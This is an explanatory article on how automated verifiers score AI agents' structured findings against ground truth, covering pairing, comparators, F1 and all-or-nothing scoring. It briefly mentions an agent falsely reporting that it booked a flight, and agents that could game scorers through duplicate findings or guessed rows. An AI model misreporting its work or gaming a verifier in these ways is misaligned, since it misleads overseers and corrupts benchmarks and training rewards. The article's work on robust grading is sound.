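# Partial-credit automated verifiers for structured agent outputs checked against ground truth

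## What does a partial-credit verifier do?

A partial-credit verifier is software that compares an AI agent's work with a list of correct answers and returns a score between 0 and 1. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a database, until it finishes a task. Developers ask agents to audit code for security flaws, diagnose outages or fill tables from long documents, and the answer is often a list of findings. Each finding has named fields, such as the component that failed, the cause and the time. The list that the verifier treats as correct is called the ground truth, and each item in it is a reference finding.

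The scores are mainly used to rank agents on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems) and to provide the reward in reinforcement learning (a training method that makes rewarded behavior more frequent). Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* that both uses need trustworthy grades. Errors in the verifier carry over into published rankings or the behavior of the next model.

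A verifier also needs a clear definition of what it is grading. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, separates the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes verifiers automatically, makes it a rule that when the final state bears on a requirement, the verifier grades by that state, even if the agent's account contradicts it. In a findings task, the submitted list normally serves as the outcome, so an agent that remarks that the backups looked odd but submits no finding about them gets no credit for the remark.

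### An outage report

Suppose an online shop breaks down and an agent with access to the logs must report what failed, why, and when each failure began. The ground truth lists four findings, and the agent submits five.

| List | Component | Cause | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | checkout service | memory limit too low | 14:05 |
| Ground truth | payment gateway | expired certificate | 14:10 |
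| Ground truth | search index | feature flag disabled | 14:30 |
| Ground truth | backup job | full disk | 15:00 |
| Submission | checkout service | memory limit too low | 14:05 |
| Submission | payment gateway | expired certificate | 14:25 |
| Submission | search index | configuration changed | 14:30 |
| Submission | checkout | too little memory allowed | 14:05 |
| Submission | mail queue | blocked | 14:40 |

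The agent gets the checkout service exactly right. It correctly names the gateway's expired certificate but puts the onset fifteen minutes late. For the search index, it reports a configuration change, which is true but too vague. The change was to a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off, and an engineer could not tell from the agent's entry what to switch back on. The next entry repeats the checkout finding in other words. The mail queue does not appear in the ground truth, so we cannot tell from that alone whether the queue was really blocked. No entry mentions the backup job.

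### From two lists to one number

A verifier gets from these nine entries to a score in five steps: it parses, pairs, compares, credits and combines.

The verifier first parses the agent's text into fields. Agents usually submit findings in JSON, a text format of named values, and the verifier cannot check the onset if it cannot find it in the submission. It then pairs submitted findings with reference findings. Here two entries could match the checkout service, and the mail queue has no obvious match. Next, the verifier compares each pair field by field. It uses a rule called a comparator to decide whether two values count as the same, for example whether to accept 14:25 for 14:10, or "configuration changed" for "feature flag disabled". It credits each comparison with a number between 0 and 1, then combines these numbers into a single score that also accounts for whatever the agent left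 out or added.

A weighted average is the plainest way to combine. *ClawForge* (2026), which generates test tasks for agents that work at a command line, scores a task with checks 1 to *n* as

$$\text{score} = \frac{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_n c_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

where *c* is the credit for a check, from 0 to 1, and *w* is its weight.

OpenAI's *Graders*, the manual for a feature that the company is now retiring, gives a simple example in which an agent returns one record with a name and an email address. The grader compares it with a single reference record, so it doesn't have to pair records first. It scores the name by string similarity, which tolerates some misspelling, and gives the email 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. It then takes the mean of the two scores, so a record gets at most 0.5 if the email is wrong and at least 0.5 if it is right.

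When an answer is a list, the verifier must pair its items with those in the ground truth. A verifier in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) does this for a task much like the shop outage. Agents diagnose faults in software that runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, and return a JSON list of components, marking those they hold responsible. Kubernetes adds random suffixes to its names, so an agent may blame "load-generator-c7cbc4c99-xyz12" where the ground truth has "load-generator-pod-1". The ground truth therefore includes a text pattern for each component and groups of aliases, so an agent that blames the load generator's service gets credit even though the reference names the pod behind it. After matching the names, the verifier measures how well the two lists of responsible components agree and scores the agent's explanation of the cause as 0, 0.5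 or 1. A language model does all of this in a single call, although an ordinary program could match the names to patterns. Evaluating one agent on 50 scenarios, with five runs of each, takes 250 calls.

### Precision, recall and F1

An agent can leave out findings that are in the reference or include findings that are not. Recall is the share of reference findings that the submission contains. Precision is the share of submitted findings that match the reference.

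$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference findings matched}}{\text{all reference findings}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{submitted findings matched}}{\text{all submitted findings}}$$

Take a code audit with ten known flaws. An agent submits eight findings and six of them match, each a different flaw. Its recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and its precision is 6/8, or 0.75. F1 folds the two into one number by taking their harmonic mean:

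$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The audit's F1, the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, is about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. For example, another agent that caught all ten flaws by listing a hundred suspicions would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18.

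F1 weights precision and recall equally, but users often care more about one than the other. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, gives the example of a hiring tool. An employer who cares most about not missing strong candidates needs recall, while one who cares most about filtering out weak candidates needs precision. The formulas also assume that a finding either matches or doesn't. The gateway entry in the outage report is right in two fields and wrong in the third, so a verifier needs a further rule for such entries before it can count matches.

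### Two meanings of "false positive"

The term "false positive" causes confusion because the agent and the verifier can each produce one. An engineer reading the outage report would use it for an alarm about a mail queue that was working normally. Researchers who study verifiers use it for a verifier's error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response and a false negative as the rejection of a correct one.

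Researchers who study verifiers can use "false positive" in opposite ways. Dücker and colleagues had human experts judge 2,464 grading criteria, of which 66.3% were met. A verifier that always answered "met" would have been 66.3% accurate without detecting any failures. To avoid rewarding this, they measure how well a verifier finds unmet criteria, which makes "unmet" the positive class. A false positive then means that the verifier marked a met criterion as unmet, which Gupta and Joshi would call a false negative.

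An unlisted finding is a submitted finding that matches nothing in the ground truth, whether it is true or false. A spurious finding is an unlisted finding that is false. A verifier makes a false accept when it gives credit to wrong work, and a false reject when it denies credit to correct work. These terms keep the agent's errors separate from the verifier's. Suppose an agent reports a blocked mail queue that the ground truth doesn't list. If the queue was fine, the finding is spurious, and the verifier makes a false accept only if it gives the finding credit. If the queue was blocked and the verifier marks the agent down for reporting it, the verifier has made a false reject and the agent has made no error.

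### Code or a language model

Ordinary code or a language model can do any of the five steps. A language model that serves as all or part of a verifier is called a judge.

According to Anthropic's guide, code-based graders are fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug. But they are brittle and reject valid answers in a form the programmer did not foresee, as when a checker expecting 96.124991… penalized 96.12. Model-based graders can handle free text and nuance, but they cost more, can give different verdicts on the same answer, and need calibration against human graders. Anthropic recommends using deterministic code where possible and a model where necessary.

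*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of 108 long office and computing tasks, illustrates that advice. Programs inspect files and application states wherever they can. Judges handle questions such as whether an email suits its context, and they account for 11.53% of the total score. The team accepts a judge's prompt only after it has proved consistently accurate on examples of both correct work and similar-looking wrong work. The International Network likewise wants evaluators to check judges against human verdicts on a representative sample. It also warns that automation in general leads designers to drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. In an outage report, a program can easily check the onset to the minute, but the engineer fixing the shop probably cares far more about the cause.

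The two kinds of grader also tend to err in different directions, though what a checker tests and who built it predict the direction better than its type does. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The survey does not support a general rule that code is strict and models are lenient. Unit tests, which are code, often pass faulty programs because they don't trigger the fault. In another study, one model-based verifier, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

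A mixture of code and a judge looks sensible for the shop outage. Code can parse the lists, compare the onsets and look up component names in a table of aliases. The judge can then decide only whether the two causes in each pair describe the same fault, and people can check those decisions by hand.

### Partial credit or all or nothing

Many verifiers report only pass or fail. The argument for partial credit is that pass or fail hides differences that matter. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, which is clearly better than an agent that fails immediately. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a proposal for measuring reliability on long tasks, compares an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks with one that completes a single subtask; pass-or-fail scoring gives both zero. This scoring discards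 more information as tasks get longer. In the original *OSWorld 2.0* tests, in June 2026, the best agent finished 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. For training, OpenAI also recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve, because the training process can then detect which changes helped.

All-or-nothing grading also magnifies the effect of the verifier's own mistakes. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) graded security reports against an inventory of known weaknesses, using lists of yes-or-no checks. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, independently of one another, requiring every check to pass accepts only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct reports. With one list of checks written by a model, requiring every check to pass accepted 5.6% of correct reports, while allowing one failure accepted 69.4%.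 However, allowing one failure also accepts a report whose only real flaw is caught by a single check. Many of the faulty checks required things the task had never asked for, such as advice on repairs, and removing those checks would be better than tolerating their failures.

The argument against partial credit rests on what the user needs. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, describe tasks from Harvey, a company that builds AI for law firms. One task asks for a memo on the contracts that a takeover would disturb, and its 57 criteria cover nine planted issues. A task counts as complete only if every criterion passes. Grupen and colleagues write that a report that finds eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete", because the missing risk could change the economics of the deal or surface after closing.

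Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring can give very different results. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which runs Harvey's benchmark on tasks withheld from the public, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria in November 2026 but fully passed only 27.1% of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% and passed 16.3%. Harvey's public tasks average about sixty criteria each. If the withheld tasks are similar, an agent that met 96.3% of the criteria and missed the rest at random would pass roughly one task in ten, so the misses must be concentrated in some of the tasks. Partial-credit scores don't show this concentration, and they can rank agents differently. Qwen 4 Max met slightly more criteria than Muse Ember (95.7% against 95.5%) but passed fewer tasks (21.3% against 25.0%). All-or-nothing scoring is more sensitive to faulty criteria. Before this version, Harvey removed 17 criteria that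 no agent could satisfy. Each had slightly lowered an agent's partial-credit score on one task, but under all-or-nothing scoring, a single one made its task impossible to pass.

Strict all-or-nothing scoring suits work that is worthless or dangerous when incomplete, provided that somebody has checked the criteria with unusual care. An incomplete outage report is usually still useful, because an engineer who learns about an expired certificate can renew it while a colleague looks for other faults. Designers can also combine strict and partial scoring, for instance with a gate, a check whose failure sets the whole score to zero or caps it. *ClawForge* reports both a strict pass rate and a partial score from the same set of checks, which takes almost no extra work. Developers who record the credit for every item can compute the strict result later, which is safer than recording only a "fail"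 that doesn't show which items were correct.

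## How does the verifier pair submitted findings with reference findings?

A verifier has to parse a submission before it can pair findings. Designers can make parsing easier by specifying the format in the task. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang et al., 2025) gave web-searching agents 200 large tables to fill. The tasks name the columns and ask for a Markdown table, which is plain text with columns separated by vertical bars.

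*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) is a Korean benchmark of 228 tables that follows the same design but has a more tolerant parser, which accepts JSON, Markdown tables or CSV. If the output can't be parsed in any of these formats, the scorer looks for answers in the free text, but it records only recall from them and gives the table a score of zero.

That rule affects some models far more than others. Claude Opus 4.7 returned a readable table on every task, while Solar-Open-2-preview did so on 62.7% of tasks and Qwen3.6-35B on 38.6%. On one task, Qwen made 947 tool calls and still answered in prose. Solar often searched at length and then reported its findings in prose or a numbered list.

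Giving a zero to output that doesn't parse as a table is defensible, since it can't be used as one, but it mixes the ability to find facts with the ability to follow a format. Solar and another Korean model, A.X-4.0, have almost the same Row-F1 (F1 over rows in which every cell is right), at 24.4 and 24.2. A.X returned a readable table 93.4% of the time. Dividing each score by the share of tables that parsed gives about 39 for Solar and 26 for A.X. This overstates Solar's accuracy somewhat if it failed on the harder tables, but the two models clearly have different problems. Jeong publishes the parse rate beside the scores, as every benchmark of this kind should.

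### Pairing by a key

The simplest way to pair findings is by a key, a field or combination of fields that identifies each finding. In a *Ko-WideSearch* table of airlines, the key is the airline's name. In a table of regional election results, the key is the province and the election together, because each province appears once for each of two elections. The scorer pairs rows one-to-one on the key and then compares the remaining cells.

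The natural key for the outage report is the component. Using this key, the verifier pairs the two payment gateway entries even though their onsets differ. If the key also included the onset, the agent's entry would match nothing. The verifier would then count one reference finding as missing and one submitted finding as surplus, penalizing the agent twice for one error.

The key used to pair findings should contain only the fields that establish what a finding is about. *STAR-OPD* (2026), which extracts opinions from customer reviews, follows this principle. Its scorer pairs findings by target, aspect and sentiment. Each finding also includes the words that express the opinion, which don't affect pairing but must be right for the finding to count as fully correct.

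*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to radiology reports. Its verifier pairs "moderate pulmonary edema" with "no pulmonary edema" because both concern the same condition, then records one error. It does the same when a finding confuses left and right. It does not pair findings in different organs.

Exact key matching can easily fail when agents choose their own names. "Checkout" does not equal "checkout service", so the verifier needs an alias table or some other way to recognize the name. The penalty for a missed key can be severe. In *SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark for scientific search agents, a submission gets a recall of zero if it lacks the reference key, even if every other cell is right.

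Keys can also repeat. If several submitted rows share the reference key, *SciExplore* scores the row with the most correct cells. An agent could exploit this by guessing, with one row for each possible value, so a verifier with this rule should also penalize surplus rows. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) uses a stricter scorer that pairs only findings with the same name. When a name repeats, the scorer uses the overlap between locations to decide which submitted finding to pair with which reference finding.

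### Pairing by similarity

Free-text findings often have no usable key, so a verifier can instead compute a similarity score for every possible pair and accept pairs that score above a threshold. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for code review, in which an agent comments on defects in a proposed change. Each comment gets a location score, weighted 70% for the right file, 15% for closeness to the right line, and 15% for overlap with the right block of changed code. The verifier averages the location score with BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. It then pairs each submitted comment with the reference comment that gives the highest score, and counts the submitted comment as correct if that score exceeds the threshold.

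These weights make it hard to choose a good threshold. Suppose one comment identifies the right line but describes the defect in completely different words. Its location score is 1 and its BLEU score is 0, so its total score is 0.50. Another comment describes a different problem in the same file, more than five lines away and in a different block. The rule gives it 0.1 for line closeness, so its location score is 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.715. If it shares enough phrases with the reference for a BLEU score of 0.30, its total score is 0.51, so no threshold can accept the correct comment and reject the wrong one.

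### Why duplicates need a rule

*CodeFuse-CR-Bench* also lets two comments match the same reference. Precision and recall both use the number of correctly matched comments as the numerator, so an agent that reports one defect twice can get credit for finding two.

The outage report contains such a repeat, because both checkout entries have the same best match in the ground truth. We assume for now that the verifier recognizes both names and counts any finding paired by component as a match, whatever its other fields contain. Under this assumption, the agent has found three of the four reference findings, but its score depends on how the verifier counts the repeat.

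| Counting rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each finding takes its best match, and one count serves for both measures | 4/4 | 4/5 | 0.89 |
| Recall counts reference findings matched, precision counts submitted findings that match | 3/4 | 4/5 | 0.77 |
| One-to-one pairing, with the repeat set aside | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| One-to-one pairing, with the repeat counted as surplus | 3/4 | 3/5 | 0.67 |

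Under the best-match rule with a single count, the agent gets perfect recall even though it never mentioned the backup job. An agent that submitted four wordings of the checkout fault and nothing else would score even higher, with an F1 of 1.

One-to-one pairing uses each reference finding and each submitted finding at most once. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, use it for agents that search computer systems for security flaws, so that repeated reports of one flaw don't inflate the number of flaws found. They suggest counting duplicates as a separate metric. The designer still has to decide whether a repeat lowers precision. In an outage report, a single repeat takes the engineer a few seconds to read, so ignoring it seems fair. If agents submit hundreds of findings, repeats become a burden and should lower precision.

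Duplicates can be very common when a system combines several searches. *One note in three* (2026) used several automated passes to look for errors in each medical note drafted by an AI scribe. The passes produced 618 verified findings. A language model then grouped findings within each note if a single correction would resolve them, leaving about 265 distinct errors. A hand check of 24 merged groups found two borderline cases and no wrong ones. Counting each finding as a separate error would have overstated the total by a factor of 2.3.

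### Greedy and optimal pairing

One-to-one pairing does not determine which pairs to keep. In another invented example, about a slow website, there are two reference findings and two submitted ones. The verifier has computed these similarities and accepts pairs above 0.6.

| Submitted finding | Reference: database connections used up | Reference: slow database query |
|---|---|---|
| A slow query used up the database connections | 0.9 | 0.8 |
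| No free sessions left in the database | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A greedy verifier accepts the highest-scoring pair first. It pairs the first submitted finding with the used-up connections, which scores 0.9. That leaves only the slow query for the second finding, and that pair scores 0.2, which is below the threshold. The verifier reports one match, so precision and recall are both 0.5. Pairing the first finding with the slow query and the second with the used-up connections would have let both pairs pass, and both measures would be 1.

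Some greedy verifiers go through the submission in order and pair each finding with the most similar unpaired reference finding. With these similarities, the score depends on the order of the submitted findings. The verifier finds one match if the slow-query entry comes first and two if it comes second.

Optimal assignment avoids both problems by choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here the optimal pairing totals 1.5 and the greedy one 1.1. Checking every pairing soon becomes impractical, since ten submitted findings and ten reference findings can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without checking them all. Its running time grows with the cube of the longer list's length, but *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) says this is rarely a problem because annotators' lists are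 short.

The algorithm looks for the pairing with the lowest total, so the verifier first turns each similarity into a mismatch score by subtracting it from 1. The rows of the table become (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.8). The algorithm subtracts the smallest score in each row from that row, which leaves (0, 0.1) and (0, 0.5), then does the same for each column, which leaves (0, 0) and (0, 0.4). Each subtraction lowers the total of every complete pairing by the same amount, so the pairing with the lowest total stays the same. Finally, the algorithm selects zeros so that each row and column has exactly one, which pairs the first finding with the slow query and the second with the used-up connections. Larger tables may not have enough suitable zeros at this point, in which case the algorithm adjusts the scores further until they do.

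When the lists are very short, a verifier can try every possible pairing. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) describes the scoring of OpenRCA, a benchmark in which agents diagnose software failures with one or two root causes. When there are two, the scorer uses the better of the two possible pairings. It also gives zero to any submission with the wrong number of causes. That rule would be harsh for the outage report, which has five entries to compare with four reference findings. It is easier to defend in Gopal and Krishnan's experiments, because they tell their system how many causes to find.

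Optimal assignment can miss matches if the verifier applies the threshold after pairing. Suppose that one submitted finding has similarities of 0.90 and 0.65 to two reference findings, another has similarities of 0.65 and 0.45 to the same two, and the threshold is again 0.6. The assignment chooses the pairs with the highest total, 0.90 + 0.45 = 1.35, and the verifier then discards the weaker pair and reports one match. If the verifier instead removes every pair below the threshold first, the assignment chooses the two pairs at 0.65 and the verifier reports two matches. In *Redefining Instance Matching*, Großkopf, Kundu and colleagues (2026) study the same problem for objects in images and remove weak pairs first.

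Pairing findings to maximize total partial credit can undercount specific matches. *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026), in which models predict the limitations of research papers, gives a pair 1.0 for a specific match, 0.6 for a looser one and 0.2 for a match in category only. Two pairs at 0.6 add up to more than one pair at 1.0 and another at 0, so the assignment with the highest total can break up a specific match. That is reasonable for a partial-credit total but not for counting how many predictions were specifically right. The scorer therefore runs the assignment again for that count, giving credit only for specific matches.

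A verifier can also do without a threshold. *PulseBench-Tab* (2026), which scores tables extracted from documents, divides the total similarity of the optimal pairing by the length of each list to get precision and recall. In the slow-website example, both would be 1.5/2, or 0.75. This method avoids rejecting findings that fall just short of a cut-off, but it can give some credit for chance resemblance.

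### A cheap filter followed by a judge

Similarity scores are unreliable when findings describe the same fault in different words, and asking a judge about every pair is expensive. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. Its benchmark tests whether coding agents can find bugs across whole software projects. The ground truth is 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers later fixed. Agents often submit thousands of findings.

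A program first computes six similarity scores for each pair of submitted and reference findings. The scores measure the overlap in line numbers, the similarity of the descriptions, the similarity of the descriptions and code together, and the overlap in the code's words, identifiers and function calls. A pair goes to the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, if any one score reaches its threshold. The thresholds are loose because a wrongly dropped pair is never reconsidered, while a wrongly kept pair only adds a call to the judge. The judge compares the two reports to determine whether fixing the root cause of either bug would also fix the other. Each call covers one pair and doesn't include the similarity scores.

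Paina and colleagues tested the method on 307 findings from three projects, with 67 matching pairs confirmed by experts. The filter kept 2.7% of the 17,177 possible pairs, including all 67 matches. Over five runs, the judge's precision averaged 98.8% and its recall 97.6%. Each run missed one or two true matches and accepted at most one wrong pair. All the errors involved the same three pairs, where people could reasonably disagree about whether one fix would resolve both bugs.

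Matching costs $5 to $8 per 1,000 findings. The five validation runs cost $94, or about half a cent per judged pair. At that rate, judging every pair in the sample would cost about $85, and judging only the filtered pairs costs a little over $2.

The validation sample had only 67 true matches, so a single miss changes recall by 1.5 points. It also paired agents' findings with one another, whereas the benchmark pairs findings with reference bugs. The researchers had partly tuned one of the six thresholds on the same projects, but this probably didn't matter much, because the filter kept 472 of 474 duplicates on separate data.

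*PROBE* counts a reference bug as found if at least one finding matches it and counts every matching finding towards precision, without requiring one-to-one pairing. Repeating a matching finding can therefore raise precision but not recall. This method gives the outage report an F1 of 0.77.

Conde and colleagues use a judge and keep the one-to-one rule. Their judge lists every reference flaw that a finding might describe, and the Hungarian algorithm then selects the pairs, so the judge doesn't have to choose between two similar reference flaws. They also warn that the ground truth can make pairing unreliable. If a reference finding is too general, the judge cannot distinguish the particular flaw from others of its type. If it is too specific, the judge may reject an agent that found the same flaw by another route.

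### Merged and split findings

One-to-one pairing assumes that the submitted findings and the reference findings divide problems in the same way. If the agent had reported the checkout service and the payment gateway in one entry, with both causes correct, the verifier would credit one reference finding and count the other as missing. If the agent had instead split the search index fault into two entries, one of them would be left unpaired. Designers can avoid much of this by telling the agent what counts as one finding, for example one component with one cause, and writing the ground truth to the same rule.

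Where such differences remain, the verifier can relax the rule in one direction. Großkopf and colleagues recommend many-to-one matching, in which several submitted items may together cover one reference item, when the split is legitimate. They recommend one-to-many matching, in which one submitted item may cover several reference items, when the boundaries between reference items are unclear. In both cases they count items, not the links between them, so three fragments that cover one reference item count as one item found and no surplus.

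Many-to-one matching would also accept the reworded checkout entry, because the pairing alone cannot distinguish a repeat from a genuine part of an answer. One-to-many matching can give too much credit to a vague entry such as "several services failed", which might link to all four reference findings. A verifier that allows merged findings should require the entry to give the component and cause of each reference finding it gets credit for.

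Großkopf and colleagues advise against matches with many items on both sides, because such a match contains both splits and merges, and the verifier can no longer assign each error to an item. Corbière and colleagues do allow these matches. Their verifier can link "moderate bilateral pleural effusions" (fluid around both lungs) to separate findings for the right lung and the left. Radiologists who checked its decisions on 60 studies confirmed 98.5% of the matches. The method probably works there because the verifier first breaks each report into its smallest statements and then groups only statements about the same condition in the same organ.

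Looser definitions group findings that don't belong together. In the outage report, "configuration changed" loosely matches both "feature flag disabled" and "memory limit too low", because a memory limit is a configuration setting. A verifier that joined all linked findings would put the search index and the checkout service into one group, although they have different faults. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) addresses this problem when grouping reviewers' criticisms of papers. If loose matches link more than two criticisms from different reviewers, a language model reads the whole group and splits it unless every criticism raises the same issue.

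## How does it decide that two values are the same?

After a verifier pairs the agent's payment gateway entry with its reference finding, it still has to decide whether 14:25 matches 14:10. Different fields usually need different comparators. The table lists the common ones, roughly from strict to loose. The example pairs are invented, with the reference value first.

| Comparator | Rule | Wrongly rejects | Wrongly accepts |
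|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Every character is the same | "checkout service" / "Checkout service" | "03/04/2026" / "03/04/2026", where one writer means 3 April and the other 4 March |
| Normalized string | Same after removing capitals, spaces and punctuation | "full disk" / "disk full" | "version 1.12" / "version 11.2" |
| Substring | The reference appears somewhere in the answer | "full disk" / "the disk was full" | "full disk" / "not a full disk" |
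| Token overlap | The values share at least half of their distinct words | "memory limit too low" / "too little memory allowed" | "memory limit too low" / "memory limit too high" |
| Number with tolerance | Within 1% | "0.5" / "50%" | error code 502 / error code 504 |
| Date at a stated granularity | Same calendar day | 31 December, 23:30 in London / 1 January, 00:30 in Paris | 5 March, 00:10 / 5 March, 23:50, for the start of an outage |
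| URL | Same site and path, ignoring anything after "?" | a page's old address / the new address it redirects to | /orders?id=12 / /orders?id=21 |
| Set | Same items in any order | "red", "green" / "red and green" as one item | "stop server, copy files" / "copy files, stop server", where order matters |
| Symbolic equivalence | Algebra software finds the expressions equal | "2 < x < 5" / "x is between 2 and 5" | "(x − 1)(x + 1)" / "x² − 1", when the task was to factorize |
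| Judged meaning | A language model finds the meanings the same | 14:10 / 14:14, when the judge misapplies a five-minute tolerance | "feature flag disabled" / "configuration changed" |

A looser comparator doesn't always help. "Memory limit too low" shares two of six distinct words with its paraphrase "too little memory allowed", but three of five with its opposite, "memory limit too high". Any word-overlap threshold that accepts the paraphrase therefore also accepts the opposite diagnosis.

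Verifiers often choose how to compare values based on their type. Jeong's *Ko-WideSearch* scorer strips thousands separators and units from numbers, so "12,742 km" matches "12742". It also allows a relative tolerance for large measurements. It compares dates at the precision both values share. For names and places, it normalizes the text, then checks for substring matches and token overlap.

Jeong first needed this comparator to build the ground truth. The pipeline looked up each value in two independent sources and dropped any column where they disagreed. A naive comparator dropped stable columns, such as the diameters of planets, because only one source included a comma or a unit. These false rejects would have made the benchmark smaller.

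### Why string matching is brittle

A string comparator tests for one written form of the answer. If the reference is "full disk", an exact comparator accepts only those nine characters, so an agent that writes "no space left on device" gets no credit for a correct diagnosis. Wrong answers rarely match the reference exactly, so almost all of the comparator's errors are rejections of correct answers written differently. Normalization removes only the variations a programmer anticipated, such as capitals and spacing.

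This kind of error lowers the scores of good agents more than those of bad ones, because good agents produce more right answers for the comparator to reject. Jeong measured the effect by using GPT-5.4-mini as a judge to recheck every name, place and free-text cell that the *Ko-WideSearch* comparator had marked wrong. Row-F1 rose by 0.8 to 4.9 points across nine models, and the weakest models gained least. The judge reversed 35% of the rejections it reviewed for GPT-5.5 but only 9% for K-EXAONE, a weaker Korean model.

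The comparator was fairly tolerant but still understated the strong models' lead, though by only a few points. The judge reviewed only rejected cells, so it could not lower a score or catch a wrong cell that the comparator had accepted. Jeong kept the deterministic scorer for the main results so that anyone could reproduce them.

The losses are far larger when a comparator built for one kind of answer has to handle others. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions from physics, chemistry, finance and other subjects, and tested two verifiers on a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based verifier built on Math-Verify, a library for comparing mathematical expressions, accepted 22.2% of the answers. A small language model they had trained to verify answers accepted 78.7%.

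The rule-based verifier did worst on lists and free strings. It also failed on some multiple-choice questions, because a model had written out the text of an option where the reference gave its letter. The difference between the verifiers was especially large in physics and engineering, where answers take many forms, and smaller in economics, where more of the questions are multiple choice. Three of the rejected answers show the range of the problem:

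| Reference | Rejected answer | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 J | 4.9 N·m | Two names for the same unit of work |
| x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t | 4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t | The labels |
| 30.0 torr, 26.3 torr | A sentence giving 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol | The sentence and one extra digit |

The experiment measures only false rejects. Gemini had already approved every answer in the sample, so a verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The small model was also trained on Gemini's verdicts, which probably raised its agreement with them. These limitations don't explain the rule-based verifier's poor result. Even if Gemini had wrongly approved a quarter of the sample, the rules would have rejected about 70% of the correct answers.

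The component and cause in an outage report are strings inside a list, which is the territory where Ma and colleagues found rules weakest.

Surprisingly, the false rejections did only modest damage in training. Ma and colleagues trained the same four-billion-parameter model for 120 steps with each verifier. It scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multi-subject exam, with the model-based verifier and 58.1% with the rule-based one. On mathematics the difference was 0.4 points. Presumably the rule-based verifier still accepted enough correct answers to reward good reasoning. In a benchmark, however, every false rejection directly lowers the published score.

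### How close is close enough for a number?

Numbers seem easier than text, because a designer can simply allow some tolerance. The difficulty is choosing it. *CORE-Bench* (2024) gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks for particular results. Its designers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which one further run should fall. For *n* runs with mean *x̄* and standard deviation *s*, the interval is

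$$\bar{x} \pm t \, s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

where *t* comes from a statistical table and is about 4.30 for three runs. Suppose the runs give 96.10, 96.12 and 96.14. The standard deviation is 0.02, so the verifier accepts anything from about 96.02 to 96.22.

Only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions had answers that varied from run to run. For the other 164, the three runs agreed, so the standard deviation was zero and the interval had no width. A rule meant to be lenient therefore required exact equality on those questions. This is how a grader could penalize 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, the example Anthropic gives.

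Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark and later 95%. Fixing rigid number matching explains only part of that rise. Some tasks were ambiguous, some had random results that no agent could reproduce exactly, and the first test used a restrictive scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 account by the benchmark's team, reports that switching the scaffold to Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%, and that corrections to grading and tasks then raised it to 95%. The team checked the agent's answers to eight tasks by hand and marked them correct, and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

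The scaffold accounts for 36 points and the corrections for 17, but this split depends on the order of the changes. The same corrections would probably have added less to the original run, because the weaker scaffold produced fewer right answers for the grader to reject. The team had not noticed these errors when it built the benchmark; the best agents then scored around 20%.

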